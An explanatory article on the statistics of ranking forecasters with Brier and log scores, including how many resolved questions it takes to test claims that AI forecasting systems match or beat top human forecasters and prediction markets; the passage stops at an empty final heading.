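# How many resolved questions it takes to rank forecasters with Brier and log scores

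## How forecasts are scored and what a superhuman forecaster would have to show

A probabilistic forecast states the chance that an event will happen by a given date, such as a 30% chance that a company files for a stock-market listing before mid-March. In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for the same set of questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran large tournaments, picked its "superforecasters" by their rank at the end of seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions each, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Systems built on large language models now enter tournaments too, and some observers think they forecast at least as well as the best people.

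A claim to forecast better than the best people is hard to check. Suppose a machine gives an event 80% and the best human judge gives it 60%. The judge can read the machine's reasoning and catch a misread date or an arithmetic error. Beyond that, the judge can hardly tell whether the machine has found something the judge missed or made a mistake. Checking is even harder when a forecast draws on a lot of reading. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model does in half an hour research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few judges could retrace.

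The remaining check is outcomes, which come slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that forecasting research has to stick to short-term questions because scientists do not want to wait fifty years for a result. Each outcome also carries little information. If the event happens, it favours the 80% forecast over the 60% forecast by odds of only 4 to 3, and if it does not, it favours the 60% forecast by 2 to 1. Judging between forecasters therefore requires a score that can be added up over many resolved questions (questions whose outcomes are known).

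### The Brier score and the log score

The two main scores for forecasts are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, whatever happens. Some researchers, including Atanasov and Himmelstein, double the score, giving a range of 0 to 2, so numbers from different papers may not be directly comparable. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Full confidence in the right outcome scores 0 and any other forecast scores below 0, so higher is better.

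A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Its log scores in the same two cases are −0.22 and −1.61.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Under this rule, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast scores higher, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% forecast.

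The same thing shows up if the true chance of an event is 80% and forecasters try different numbers:

| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Expected Brier score | Log score if Yes | Log score if No | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.170 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.53 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.160 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.170 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.54 |
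| 99% | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.196 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |

The forecaster who says 99% has the best score of the four whenever the event happens, which is four times out of five. The forecaster who says 80%, the true probability, scores best only over many questions. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

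### What a perfect forecaster scores

Write θ for the true probability: the chance of the event given everything that anyone could have known when the forecast was made. Nobody ever observes θ. It is an assumption that makes the analysis possible, and a perfect forecaster is by definition one who reports it. Write p for the machine's forecast. With probability θ the event happens and the Brier score is (1−p)²; with probability 1−θ it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

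θ(1−p)² + (1−θ)p² = θ − 2θp + p² = θ(1−θ) + (p−θ)².

The second term, (p−θ)², is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when p equals θ, which proves that the Brier score is proper. The first term, θ(1−θ), depends only on the question, so no skill can reduce it. It is also large: 0.25 for an event at even odds, 0.16 at 80%, and 0.09 at 90%.

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event scores poorly on uncertain questions. On even-odds events, that forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to everything. A mediocre forecaster who says 85% on questions whose true probability is 95% averages 0.0575, a much better score. Raw scores from different question lists are therefore nearly useless for comparing skill. The bots in Metaculus's AI tournament scored worse against a fixed chance baseline in the last quarter of 2024 than in the quarter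 before. Metaculus strongly believed that the bots had improved, and attributed the drop to its decision to ask more uncertain questions.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes the θ(1−θ) term. If q is the human's forecast, the difference between the human's and the machine's expected Brier scores is (q−θ)² − (p−θ)². A contest is meant to estimate the long-run average of this difference per question, called the gap. A positive gap favours the machine. The gap is usually small because squaring shrinks small errors. For example, a human who is off by 10 percentage points on every question trails a perfect machine by 0.01.

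### Chance, significance and power

Cancelling θ(1−θ) removes the question's difficulty from the expected difference, but the actual difference still depends on luck. Suppose every question is like a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The machine knows this and always says 60%, while the human always says 50%. The machine's Brier score is 0.09 better than the human's on each head and 0.11 worse on each tail, so it loses on 40% of the questions even though its forecasts are perfect. Its average advantage is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01, the gap just mentioned.

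After 100 questions, the machine's average lead will be around 0.01, and the standard error measures how far it typically falls from that value. The score difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.098. Averaging over n independent questions divides that by the square root of n, so the standard error for 100 questions is 0.0098, about as large as the lead itself. The human, who knows nothing about the coin, finishes ahead in about 13% of such 100-question contests.

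Statisticians use a significance test to guard against lucky winners. If two forecasters are equally good in the long run, the measured average difference between their scores will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, in only about 5% of contests. Under the usual two-sided test, a lead larger than that is therefore significant. The 95% confidence interval in contest reports uses the same calculation and is the measured average plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors. In the coin contest, the machine needs at least 65 heads for a significant lead, which happens about 18% of the time with a coin that averages 60.

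That 18% is the power of the contest, the probability that the test detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. On a bell curve, 80% of results exceed the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors larger than that. The smallest detectable gap is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. For 100 coin tosses it is 0.027, nearly three times the perfect machine's true advantage. The machine would need about 750 tosses to have an 80% chance of a significant win.

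A contest without a statistically significant result shows very little by itself. The two forecasters may be equally good, or the contest may have had too few questions to tell them apart.

### Metaculus's head-to-head score

Metaculus tests AI systems against its Pro forecasters, whom it pays and selects for their strong records. For each question, it subtracts the Pros' log score from the machine's and multiplies the difference by 100. If p is the machine's probability and q the Pros', the result is 100 × ln(p/q) if the event happens and 100 × ln((1−p)/(1−q)) if it does not. Numeric questions use the probability density at the value that came up instead of a probability. A positive score favours the machine. In the opening example, where the machine forecast 80% and the human 60%, the machine earns 29 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it does not. These scores are the example's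 odds of 4 to 3 and 2 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. Metaculus then applies a paired t-test to the log scores, called "paired" because it uses the difference on each question, as in the coin contest.

What a point is worth takes a little more algebra. Against a perfect human, a machine that says p when the truth is θ loses on average

100 × [θ ln(θ/p) + (1−θ) ln((1−θ)/(1−p))]

points per question. At even odds this comes to one point when p is about 7 percentage points off, at 43% or 57%. Like the Brier gap, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error of 14 percentage points costs four points. Real opponents make errors of their own, and then the gap is the difference between two such losses. A human who is off by 10 percentage points at even odds and a machine that is off by 7 are also about one point apart. Towards the extremes a smaller error is enough: when the true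 probability is 10%, a forecast of just under 15% already costs a point.

By this measure the contests have become close. In the first months of 2026, a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score relative to the Pros ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero, but Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* says the outcome "should not be confused with a tie".

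### Four things that "superhuman" can mean

Public claims about AI forecasters are often imprecise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that they "equal or beat" top human performance, which combines two claims that need different evidence. To show that the machine is better, a contest must rule out a gap of zero, while to show that the two are equal, it must rule out every gap large enough to matter, in both directions, and this takes a narrow confidence interval. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its case on several models being statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. A small contest can produce that result even when the forecasters are quite unequal.

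The other ambiguity is which forecasters the system has to beat. The easiest opponent is a typical experienced forecaster, but even then the result depends on how that group is defined. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, a seasonal contest open to the public, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against a field of 1,130 humans, which puts it in the top 3%. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* also reports that the bot ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, behind most of them. Tournament rank depends on total points, and a skipped question earns none, so much of the larger field was hardly competing.

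Beating the best individual is harder. Metaculus reported that all ten Pros outscored every bot in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten still outscored every bot that summer, even though the Pro team led the bot team by only 0.26 points. Luck complicates this comparison, since it partly determines who ranks as the "best" individual in any one contest.

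The combined forecast of an expert team is harder to beat than the forecasts of most of its members. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the median forecast of the ten Pros, who can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The median removes much of the error that individuals make separately, which is also how Metaculus explains why its community forecast beats most of the people who contribute to it. Combining forecasts also helps bots. In spring 2026, the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. A claim that "AI" has matched the experts may therefore refer to one system or to several combined. The result also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its general community by April 2026 and its Pros by the middle of 2027.

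The last comparison is with the market price. On a busy prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, the price already combines the views of everyone willing to stake money. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, estimates that the forecasts of leading language models add about 0.001 per question to the log score of such a price. That is a tenth of a head-to-head point, or the loss in log score from a price error of roughly 2 percentage points at even odds. The figure needs independent confirmation, but if it is roughly right, an advantage over the market is far harder to detect than one over a typical forecaster.

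Trading profits depend on which questions a trader bets on and how much they stake, as well as on the forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. That return is evidence about whether the market can be beaten, but it doesn't show how the same system would do on a list of questions that somebody else had chosen.

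## How many questions separate two forecasters

The coin contest needed about 750 tosses to give a perfect machine an 80% chance of a significant win over a human who was 10 percentage points off. That number comes from a short formula that also covers other true probabilities and contests where both sides make mistakes. The formula uses only the gap in average score and the variance of the score difference, which is the square of its standard deviation. The calculations below use the Brier score unless otherwise noted. They also assume independent questions, so they underestimate the number needed when questions depend on the same event.

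### The score difference as a bet

Write Y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The human's Brier score minus the machine's, which is positive when the machine did better, is

d = (q−Y)² − (p−Y)².

Both squares contain Y², which cancels when they are multiplied out:

d = q² − p² + 2(p−q)Y = 2(p−q)(Y−m), where m = (p+q)/2.

The last form is the payoff the machine would get from buying 2(p−q) contracts from the human, each paying 1 if the event happens, at a price of m, halfway between their forecasts. If p is below q, the machine sells contracts instead. In the coin contest, the machine forecasts 60% and the human 50%, so the machine buys 0.2 of a contract at 0.55. It gains 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 on heads and loses 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 on tails, the same amounts as before.

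On average Y equals θ, so the average of d is

2(p−q)(θ−m) = (q−θ)² − (p−θ)².

This is the gap, and it is positive whenever the true probability lies closer to the machine's forecast than to the human's.

Only Y is random in the formula for d. A quantity that is 1 with probability θ and otherwise 0 has variance θ(1−θ), and multiplying it by 2(p−q) multiplies the variance by the square of that number:

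variance of d = 4(p−q)²θ(1−θ).

The term θ(1−θ), which cancelled out of the expected difference, reappears in the variance of d, which measures the role of luck. This variance also depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. If the forecasters give the same probability, d is zero whatever happens, and the question provides no evidence about which of them is better.

### From the variance to a number of questions

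The standard error is the square root of variance/n. Setting the gap to 2.8 standard errors, for 80% power, and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × variance / gap².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, and squaring it before rounding gives 7.85. A contest designed for 90% power would need about a third more questions.

Now suppose the machine is perfect and the human is off by the same error e on every question. The gap is e² and the variance is 4e²θ(1−θ), so n = 31.4 × θ(1−θ)/e². At even odds that simplifies to 7.85/e². The counts in this table are arithmetic from the formula, not results from any contest:

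| Human's error | Gap in Brier score | Questions at even odds | Questions at θ = 20% or 80% | Questions at θ = 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 | 126 | 71 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 785 | 502 | 283 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,140 | 2,010 | 1,130 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 12,600 | 7,100 |

Halving the human's error quadruples the number of questions needed, because the gap falls to a quarter while the standard deviation falls only to a half. Fewer questions are needed when their outcomes are more predictable, because less luck is involved. The smallest counts are rough, because the bell curve fits short contests poorly.

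The better forecaster is likely to be ahead well before the lead is statistically significant. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) compares a perfect forecaster with one who is off by 10 points on events that have a 50% chance of happening. The worse forecaster still scores better 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. But even after 400 questions, the perfect forecaster's lead is statistically significant only about half the time, because the expected gap is just two standard errors. An observer who doesn't know in advance which forecaster is perfect needs a few hundred more questions to tell them apart reliably.

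### When both forecasters make errors

A perfect machine is the easiest kind to detect, so suppose instead that the machine is typically off by 10 points and the human by 12, and that their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose also that θ(1−θ) averages 0.15, as it would if the true probabilities were around 18% or 82%. The gap is 0.12² − 0.10² = 0.0044. The average squared disagreement is 0.12² + 0.10² = 0.0244, so their forecasts typically differ by nearly 16 points. The variance is then 4 × 0.0244 × 0.15 = 0.0146, and the formula gives about 5,900 questions.

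Separating a perfect machine from the same human would take about 330 questions, so the machine's errors multiply the requirement by 18. The errors shrink the gap between the two forecasters to less than a third of what it would be. They also make the forecasters disagree more, which adds luck but no evidence of skill.

The figure of 5,900 questions depends heavily on the assumption that the forecasters' errors are unrelated. Two good forecasters who read the same news will probably make some of the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't make them disagree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average squared disagreement falls to 0.0124, and the contest still needs about 3,000 questions to detect what most people would call a real but modest difference in skill.

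The variance above treats the list of questions as fixed, so the only luck is in how they turn out. But a claim that one forecaster is better in general also covers questions nobody has asked yet. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024), a paper on testing language models, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population, which makes the gap's variation from question to question another source of uncertainty. In this example, the effect is small, raising the count from about 5,900 to 6,200 if the errors follow a bell curve. It could be much larger if the machine were far better than the human on elections, say, and worse on everything else.

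### Working without the true probability

The formula contains θ, which nobody observes. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) point out in *Evaluating probability forecasts* that θ(1−θ) can't be estimated from a single outcome either. Putting the outcome in place of θ gives 1 × 0 or 0 × 1, so the estimated luck is always zero. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average score difference still converges to the true gap, with errors that follow a bell curve in the long run. For the variance, they suggest replacing θ(1−θ) with 1/4 for every question. Since θ(1−θ) never exceeds 1/4, the resulting confidence interval is, if anything, too wide.

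With this substitute, the variance of d is (p−q)². MacKay uses this to show that if the root-mean-square difference between two forecasters' forecasts is δ, the standard error of their average score difference over n questions is at most δ/√n. Contest organisers can calculate this bound before any question resolves. For forecasts that typically differ by 10 percentage points, 100 questions give a standard error of up to 0.01, so a lead smaller than about 0.02 is weak evidence that one forecaster is better.

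MacKay applied his rule of thumb to a prediction tournament he had won. His mathematics department at York ran it for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, using a version of the Brier score for three outcomes (win, draw or loss). He finished 0.002 ahead of a colleague who submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. Under his rule, a convincing margin would have been about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

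Weather forecasters get an outcome every day, and few other forecasters have their questions resolved so often. Lai and colleagues compared the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts for Queens, New York, at different lead times, from June 2007 to March 2009. A forecast made one day ahead should beat one made two days ahead, because the forecaster has an extra day of information. The one-day forecasts' Brier score was better by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.010. Each further day of lead time also made the score worse, but for two of the six steps between one and seven days the interval still included zero. So more than 650 daily forecasts were not always enough to confirm an advantage for the shorter lead time, even though that advantage was hardly in doubt. The intervals are somewhat too wide because they use the cautious 1/4. The width of the first interval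 implies that the one-day and two-day forecasts typically differed by about 13 percentage points.

Once the questions have resolved, a paired t-test does not need θ. It uses the variance of the actual score differences, which also includes any variation in the gap from one question to the next. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) shows how much that variance can differ between comparisons on the same questions. The study used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another. It measured the result in log score, but the sample-size formula works for any score whose gap and variance are known. Deliberation improved the log score by a significant 0.020 when different models shared the same information, and by 0.022, which was not significant, when the information was distributed among them.

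The reason is the standard deviation of the score differences, which was 0.117 in the comparison with shared information and 0.237 in the one with distributed information. With 202 questions, the smallest detectable gaps were 0.023 and 0.047. If the true improvements equaled the measured ones, the formula gives a requirement of about 270 questions with shared information and 910 with distributed information. The significant result was smaller than the smallest detectable gap, which can happen by chance.

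### Why both forecasters must answer the same questions

All of these numbers are for a machine and a human forecasting the same events. If you instead compare a machine's published average with a human average from a different list of events, you need many more questions to separate the two, even if the lists are equally difficult.

If the true probability θ of each question is 80%, and the machine forecasts 80% while the human forecasts 70%, the gap between their expected Brier scores is 0.01. The Brier score of a forecast p has variance (1−2p)²θ(1−θ), which is 0.0576 for the machine and 0.0256 for the human. If they answer separate lists, their scores are independent, so the variances add up to 0.0832 and the formula gives about 6,500 questions for each forecaster. If they answer the same list, the variance of the difference is 4 × 0.1² × 0.16 = 0.0064, and 502 questions are enough.

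Pairing removes about 92% of the variance here because both forecasters score well when the event happens and badly when it doesn't. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the luck they share and leaves only the luck from the 10-point difference between their forecasts.

Luck doesn't cancel on a question where the two forecasters are on opposite sides of 50%. If one says 60% and the other 40%, bad luck for one is good luck for the other, so the difference between their scores is noisier than if their luck were independent. But two good forecasters will rarely be far apart on opposite sides of 50%, and pairing nearly always helps across a whole list of questions.

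Miller recommends pairing for tests of language models in general, where it usually helps less than in forecasting. When a test has fixed right answers, two models' scores are correlated only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their scores. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.) In forecasting, both scores also depend on the same chance outcomes, so the correlation can be much higher.

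When two forecasters answer the same questions, a common mistake is to report a separate confidence interval for each and call the two indistinguishable if the intervals overlap. This loses the advantage of using the same questions. In the example, after 502 questions the machine's interval would be about 0.160 ± 0.021 and the human's about 0.170 ± 0.014. These overlap almost completely, even though a paired test on the same data has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

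*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, makes this point and describes a paired method that avoids the mistake. The method takes the difference between the two Brier scores on each question and shifts all the differences so that they average zero, as they would if the forecasters were equally good. It then draws 10,000 random samples from the shifted differences to see how large an average difference chance alone would produce. The report says that this can detect a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the true outcome. That is right, but the example makes the method look a little better than it is, because a forecaster who was closer on every question would stand out after a handful of them. Real forecasters with a small advantage are further from the outcome on many questions, like the perfect machine that lost on 40% of coin tosses, so it takes many more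 questions to detect their advantage.

### A simulated contest

Nikos Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, simulated this comparison in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. He drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and generated an outcome from each. One forecaster reported the true probabilities. The others reported them with random noise added to the log odds, ln(θ/(1−θ)), where θ is the true probability. This noise moves a forecast of 50% much more than a forecast of 99%. Its standard deviation was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Typical noise turns 50% into 62% or 38% when the standard deviation is 0.5, and into 73% or 27% when it is 1. Bosse scored every forecaster with the log score, compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one in a paired t-test, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

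A forecaster at noise level 0.5 was off by 6.5 points on average but still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question contests. A forecaster at noise level 1 did so in about 8%. Bosse also reported that with 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was significant less than half the time.

The sample-size formula gives nearly the same answers for this set-up. It predicts that the noisy forecasters would win about 24% and 9% of the 50-question contests, so it can also fill in the chance of a significant win at other lengths. The following are calculated values, not Bosse's simulated counts:

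| Noise level | Gap in log score | Significant with 100 questions | With 500 | With 1,000 | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 19,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.0075 | 9% | 27% | 48% | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 17% | 60% | 88% | 790 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 47% | 99% | over 99% | 220 |

With 100 questions, a forecaster who regularly assigns 73% or 27% to events that have a 50% chance will more likely than not escape detection, even under ideal conditions where the opponent is perfect and all the questions are independent.

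One reader of the post suggested that if two forecasts are too close for 100 questions to separate, it may not matter which is better. The reply was that being consistently off by 10 points makes a forecaster meaningfully worse, and that standard tests still have trouble detecting it.

Whether a small gap in accuracy matters depends on how often somebody uses the forecasts. One example is a decision-maker who buys protection against a possible loss whenever the forecast probability is higher than the price of protection as a fraction of the loss. If that price is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full loss, a forecast error of e costs on average e²/2 of the loss per decision. For an error of 10 points that is 0.5%, which hardly matters for one decision but adds up to almost four full losses over 785 decisions. So the reader who objects that small gaps don't matter is roughly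 right about a person with one choice to make, but wrong about a government or an insurer. The objection has little bearing on the claim that machines have overtaken people, because that claim is about which of the two is more accurate, even if the gap may be too small to matter in practice.

### How many predictions it takes to beat a market

In the preprint *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) propose a benchmark in which AI agents forecast events traded on the prediction market Polymarket. An agent's edge is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's own, so the market replaces the human in the formulas above. They derive the same variance, 4(p−q)²θ(1−θ), with q as the market price. Assuming even odds and a fixed disagreement of 15 percentage points between agent and market, they calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80% power takes about 350 predictions, and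 detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392.

These counts are for a one-sided test, which tests only whether an agent beats the market, so a smaller lead is significant. Using the two-sided test applied elsewhere in these calculations raises them to about 440 and 1,770.

The fixed disagreement is a bigger problem. The gap equals 2(p−q)(θ−m), so once the disagreement is set at 15 points, a larger edge is possible only if the true probability lies further from the midpoint between the two forecasts. Each edge therefore implies a particular pair of average errors:

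| Edge over the market | Predictions, one-sided (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov) | Predictions, two-sided | Implied error of the market | Implied error of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 7,060 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 1,770 | 11 points | 4 points |
| 0.02 | 348 | 440 | 14 points | 1 point |
| 0.05 | 56 | 71 | 24 points | 9 points |
| 0.10 | 14 | 18 | 41 points | 26 points |

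The bottom row would need only 14 predictions, but it describes a very strange market. On an event with even odds, the price would have to be about 9% while the agent said 24%. Even the row for an edge of 0.02, which the preprint describes as a well-calibrated agent, requires a market that is wrong by 14 points and an agent that is almost perfect. Busy markets are unlikely to be that far off on average. A 15-point disagreement is quite plausible by itself, but the two forecasters with errors of 10 and 12 points disagreed by about that much, and their gap was only 0.0044.

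For small edges, the same assumption can instead overstate the noise. On the preprint's leaderboard, for example, which covers 50 rounds of seven markets each, or about 350 predictions per agent, the best agent's edge is 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036. A standard error that small implies that the agent and the market typically differed by only 7 or 8 points. Detecting the agent's edge in a two-sided test would then take about 1,500 predictions, compared with about 7,400 if they differed by 15 points. According to the preprint's discussion, the standard error shrinks when agents disagree more with the market, but under its own variance formula the standard error grows.

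The leaderboard is simulated, so none of these results measure how good any AI system is. The agents are named after real models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the preprint's introduction describes a live evaluation. But according to the results section, the names are placeholders and a computer generated all the scores, using ranges from earlier research. According to the abstract of the version revised in May 2026, live results are still to come in a later revision. Three of the five simulated agents were given some information about the true probabilities that the market lacked, but even in the simulation, none of the three had a significant edge after 350 predictions.

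## Whether the Brier or the log score needs fewer questions

Nearly all of the counts above are for the Brier score, but Metaculus uses the log score to compare bots with its Pros. The choice of score hardly affects how many questions are needed if the questions in a contest are all alike. But when a contest mixes even-odds questions with rare events, ranking forecasters by one score can take twice as many questions as ranking them by the other, and the two scores can produce different winners.

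### The variance of the log-score difference

Metaculus's head-to-head score, without the factor of 100, fits on one line. If Y is again the outcome and logit p stands for the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), the machine's log score minus the human's is

d = ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + (logit p − logit q)Y.

Since Y averages θ, the gap is

θ ln(p/q) + (1−θ) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) = D(θ‖q) − D(θ‖p),

where D(θ‖p) = θ ln(θ/p) + (1−θ) ln((1−θ)/(1−p)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Multiplied by 100, it is the average loss in Metaculus points worked out earlier for a forecaster who says p when the truth is θ.

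As in the Brier derivation, only Y is random, so

variance of d = θ(1−θ)(logit p − logit q)².

If the machine is perfect and the human is off by a small error e, the gap is about e²/(2θ(1−θ)) and the log odds differ by about e/(θ(1−θ)). Substituting these into n = 7.85 × variance/gap² gives 31.4 × θ(1−θ)/e², which is the same as the Brier result.

The scores agree because each one turns a disagreement into a bet on the event. The bets differ in size, but when all the questions are alike the size doesn't matter, since it multiplies the gap and the standard deviation equally. What matters is the break-even rate, the frequency of events at which the two forecasters tie. For the Brier score this is the midpoint m between the forecasts. For the log score it is ln((1−q)/(1−p)) divided by (logit p − logit q). With either score,

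n = 7.85 × θ(1−θ)/(θ − break-even rate)².

In the coin contest, where the machine forecasts 60% and the human 50%, the break-even rate is 55% for the Brier score and 55.03% for the log score. The Brier score needs about 750 tosses and the log score about 760.

### Lists that mix likely and unlikely events

Real tournaments ask about both close elections and unlikely disasters, so the weight each score gives to each question matters. Suppose half the questions have a true probability of 50%, for which the human says 55%, and half have a true probability of 2%, for which the human says 4%. The machine always gives the true probability. The Brier score needs about 4,700 questions to rank the machine above the human, and the log score needs about 2,400.

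The rare events contribute only 14% of the total Brier gap and about 1% of the variance, so the Brier ranking depends almost entirely on the even-odds questions. The log score depends on the ratio between forecasts, so 2% and 4% differ by a factor of two, and the rare events contribute 56% of the gap and half of the variance.

The direction of the human's error matters too. These counts all come from the formula and assume a perfect machine:

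| Questions | Human's forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 55% | 3,140 | 3,130 |
| All at 2% | 4% | 1,540 | 1,950 |
| All at 2% | 0.1% | 1,700 | 830 |
| Half at 50%, half at 2% | 55% and 4% | 4,700 | 2,400 |
| Half at 50%, half at 2% | 55% and 0.1% | 4,800 | 1,400 |

When all the questions are about rare events, the log score needs more questions than the Brier score to detect someone who overstates the risk, but far fewer to detect someone who dismisses it. These counts are rough, because 830 questions with a 2% chance each produce only about 17 events.

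### The Neyman–Pearson argument

A general argument favors the log score. If the questions are independent, the log-score differences add up to the log likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the machine gave to the whole series of outcomes and the probability that the human gave to it. In 1933 Neyman and Pearson proved that when exactly two hypotheses are possible, no test with the same rate of false alarms is more powerful than one based on the likelihood ratio. So if either the machine's forecasts or the human's are exactly the true probabilities, no other score can better identify which. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, cite this result when they call the log-likelihood an optimal discriminator of wrong forecasts.

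Simulations in which one forecaster is perfect support this. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, converted bookmakers' odds for 39,343 English matches into probabilities of a home win, draw or away win. For each simulated match, he drew one set of probabilities as the truth, generated a result from it, and gave a rival forecaster a similar but wrong set. The log score ranked the perfect forecaster above the rival more often than the Brier score did, and the difference was clearest when the rival's errors were small.

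In another of his simulations, the rival sometimes gives a home win a probability of 100% when a draw has a 10% chance. The first such draw gives the rival a log score of minus infinity, so the better forecaster wins. Under the Brier score, the rival can still recover from one such miss if the contest is longer than about 20 matches.

The Neyman–Pearson test also addresses an easier problem than the paired t-test does. In the coin contest, it distinguishes between the human's forecast of a 50% chance of heads and the machine's forecast of 60%. With a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the machine, the same as in the two-sided test, it reaches 80% power after about 190 tosses. The t-test needs about 750 because its null hypothesis is that the forecasters are equally good, which implies a chance of heads of about 55%, only half as far from 60% as the human's forecast is.

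You get that saving only if you are sure that one of the forecasters is exactly right. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, both forecasters are off by 5 points, but the 190-toss test rejects the human in favour of the machine more than a quarter of the time.

### When neither forecaster is exactly right

The theorem's premise fails in every real contest, because no AI system or panel of experts will give the exact true probability on every question. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on judging forecasts of extreme events, points to a result that departures from the premise reduce power only a little if they are small in Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, a confident error about a rare event is large by that measure even when it is only a few percentage points.

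Suppose that on 98% of the questions the true probability is 50%, and the machine forecasts 50% while the human forecasts 60%. On the other 2% the true probability is 5%, which the human gets right, but the machine forecasts 0.1%. The machine is better overall under both scores, and detecting this takes about 810 questions with the Brier score and about 1,490 with the log score. The log score would need fewer questions than the Brier score without the machine's overconfident forecasts. Although only one forecast in fifty is overconfident, these forecasts reduce the machine's average log-score lead by 15% and increase the variance of the score difference by more than a third.

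*Forecaster's Dilemma* reports a similar reversal for forecasts of a number rather than a yes-or-no event. One of its simulations draws 100 outcomes from a distribution in which large positive values are fairly common. One forecaster uses a bell curve, which gives those values too little probability, and the other uses an equal blend of the bell curve and the true distribution. The blend is better under any proper score. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Over 10,000 repetitions, a test based on it detected the blend's advantage more often than a test based on the log score did, which was not the case in the paper's earlier simulations.

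The same paper compares models that forecast US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that ranks first on both scores has coefficients and volatility that can change over time. In tests against a simpler model with constant volatility, the p-values are between 0.00 and 0.06, except for the log score for growth four quarters ahead, which has a p-value of 0.37. The log scores use a bell-curve approximation to each forecast, which may partly explain that exception.

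So the theorem is a good reason to expect the log score to do well when the better forecaster's probabilities are all close to right, including those for rare events. It doesn't guarantee this when that forecaster is usually better but occasionally far too confident.

### One confident miss

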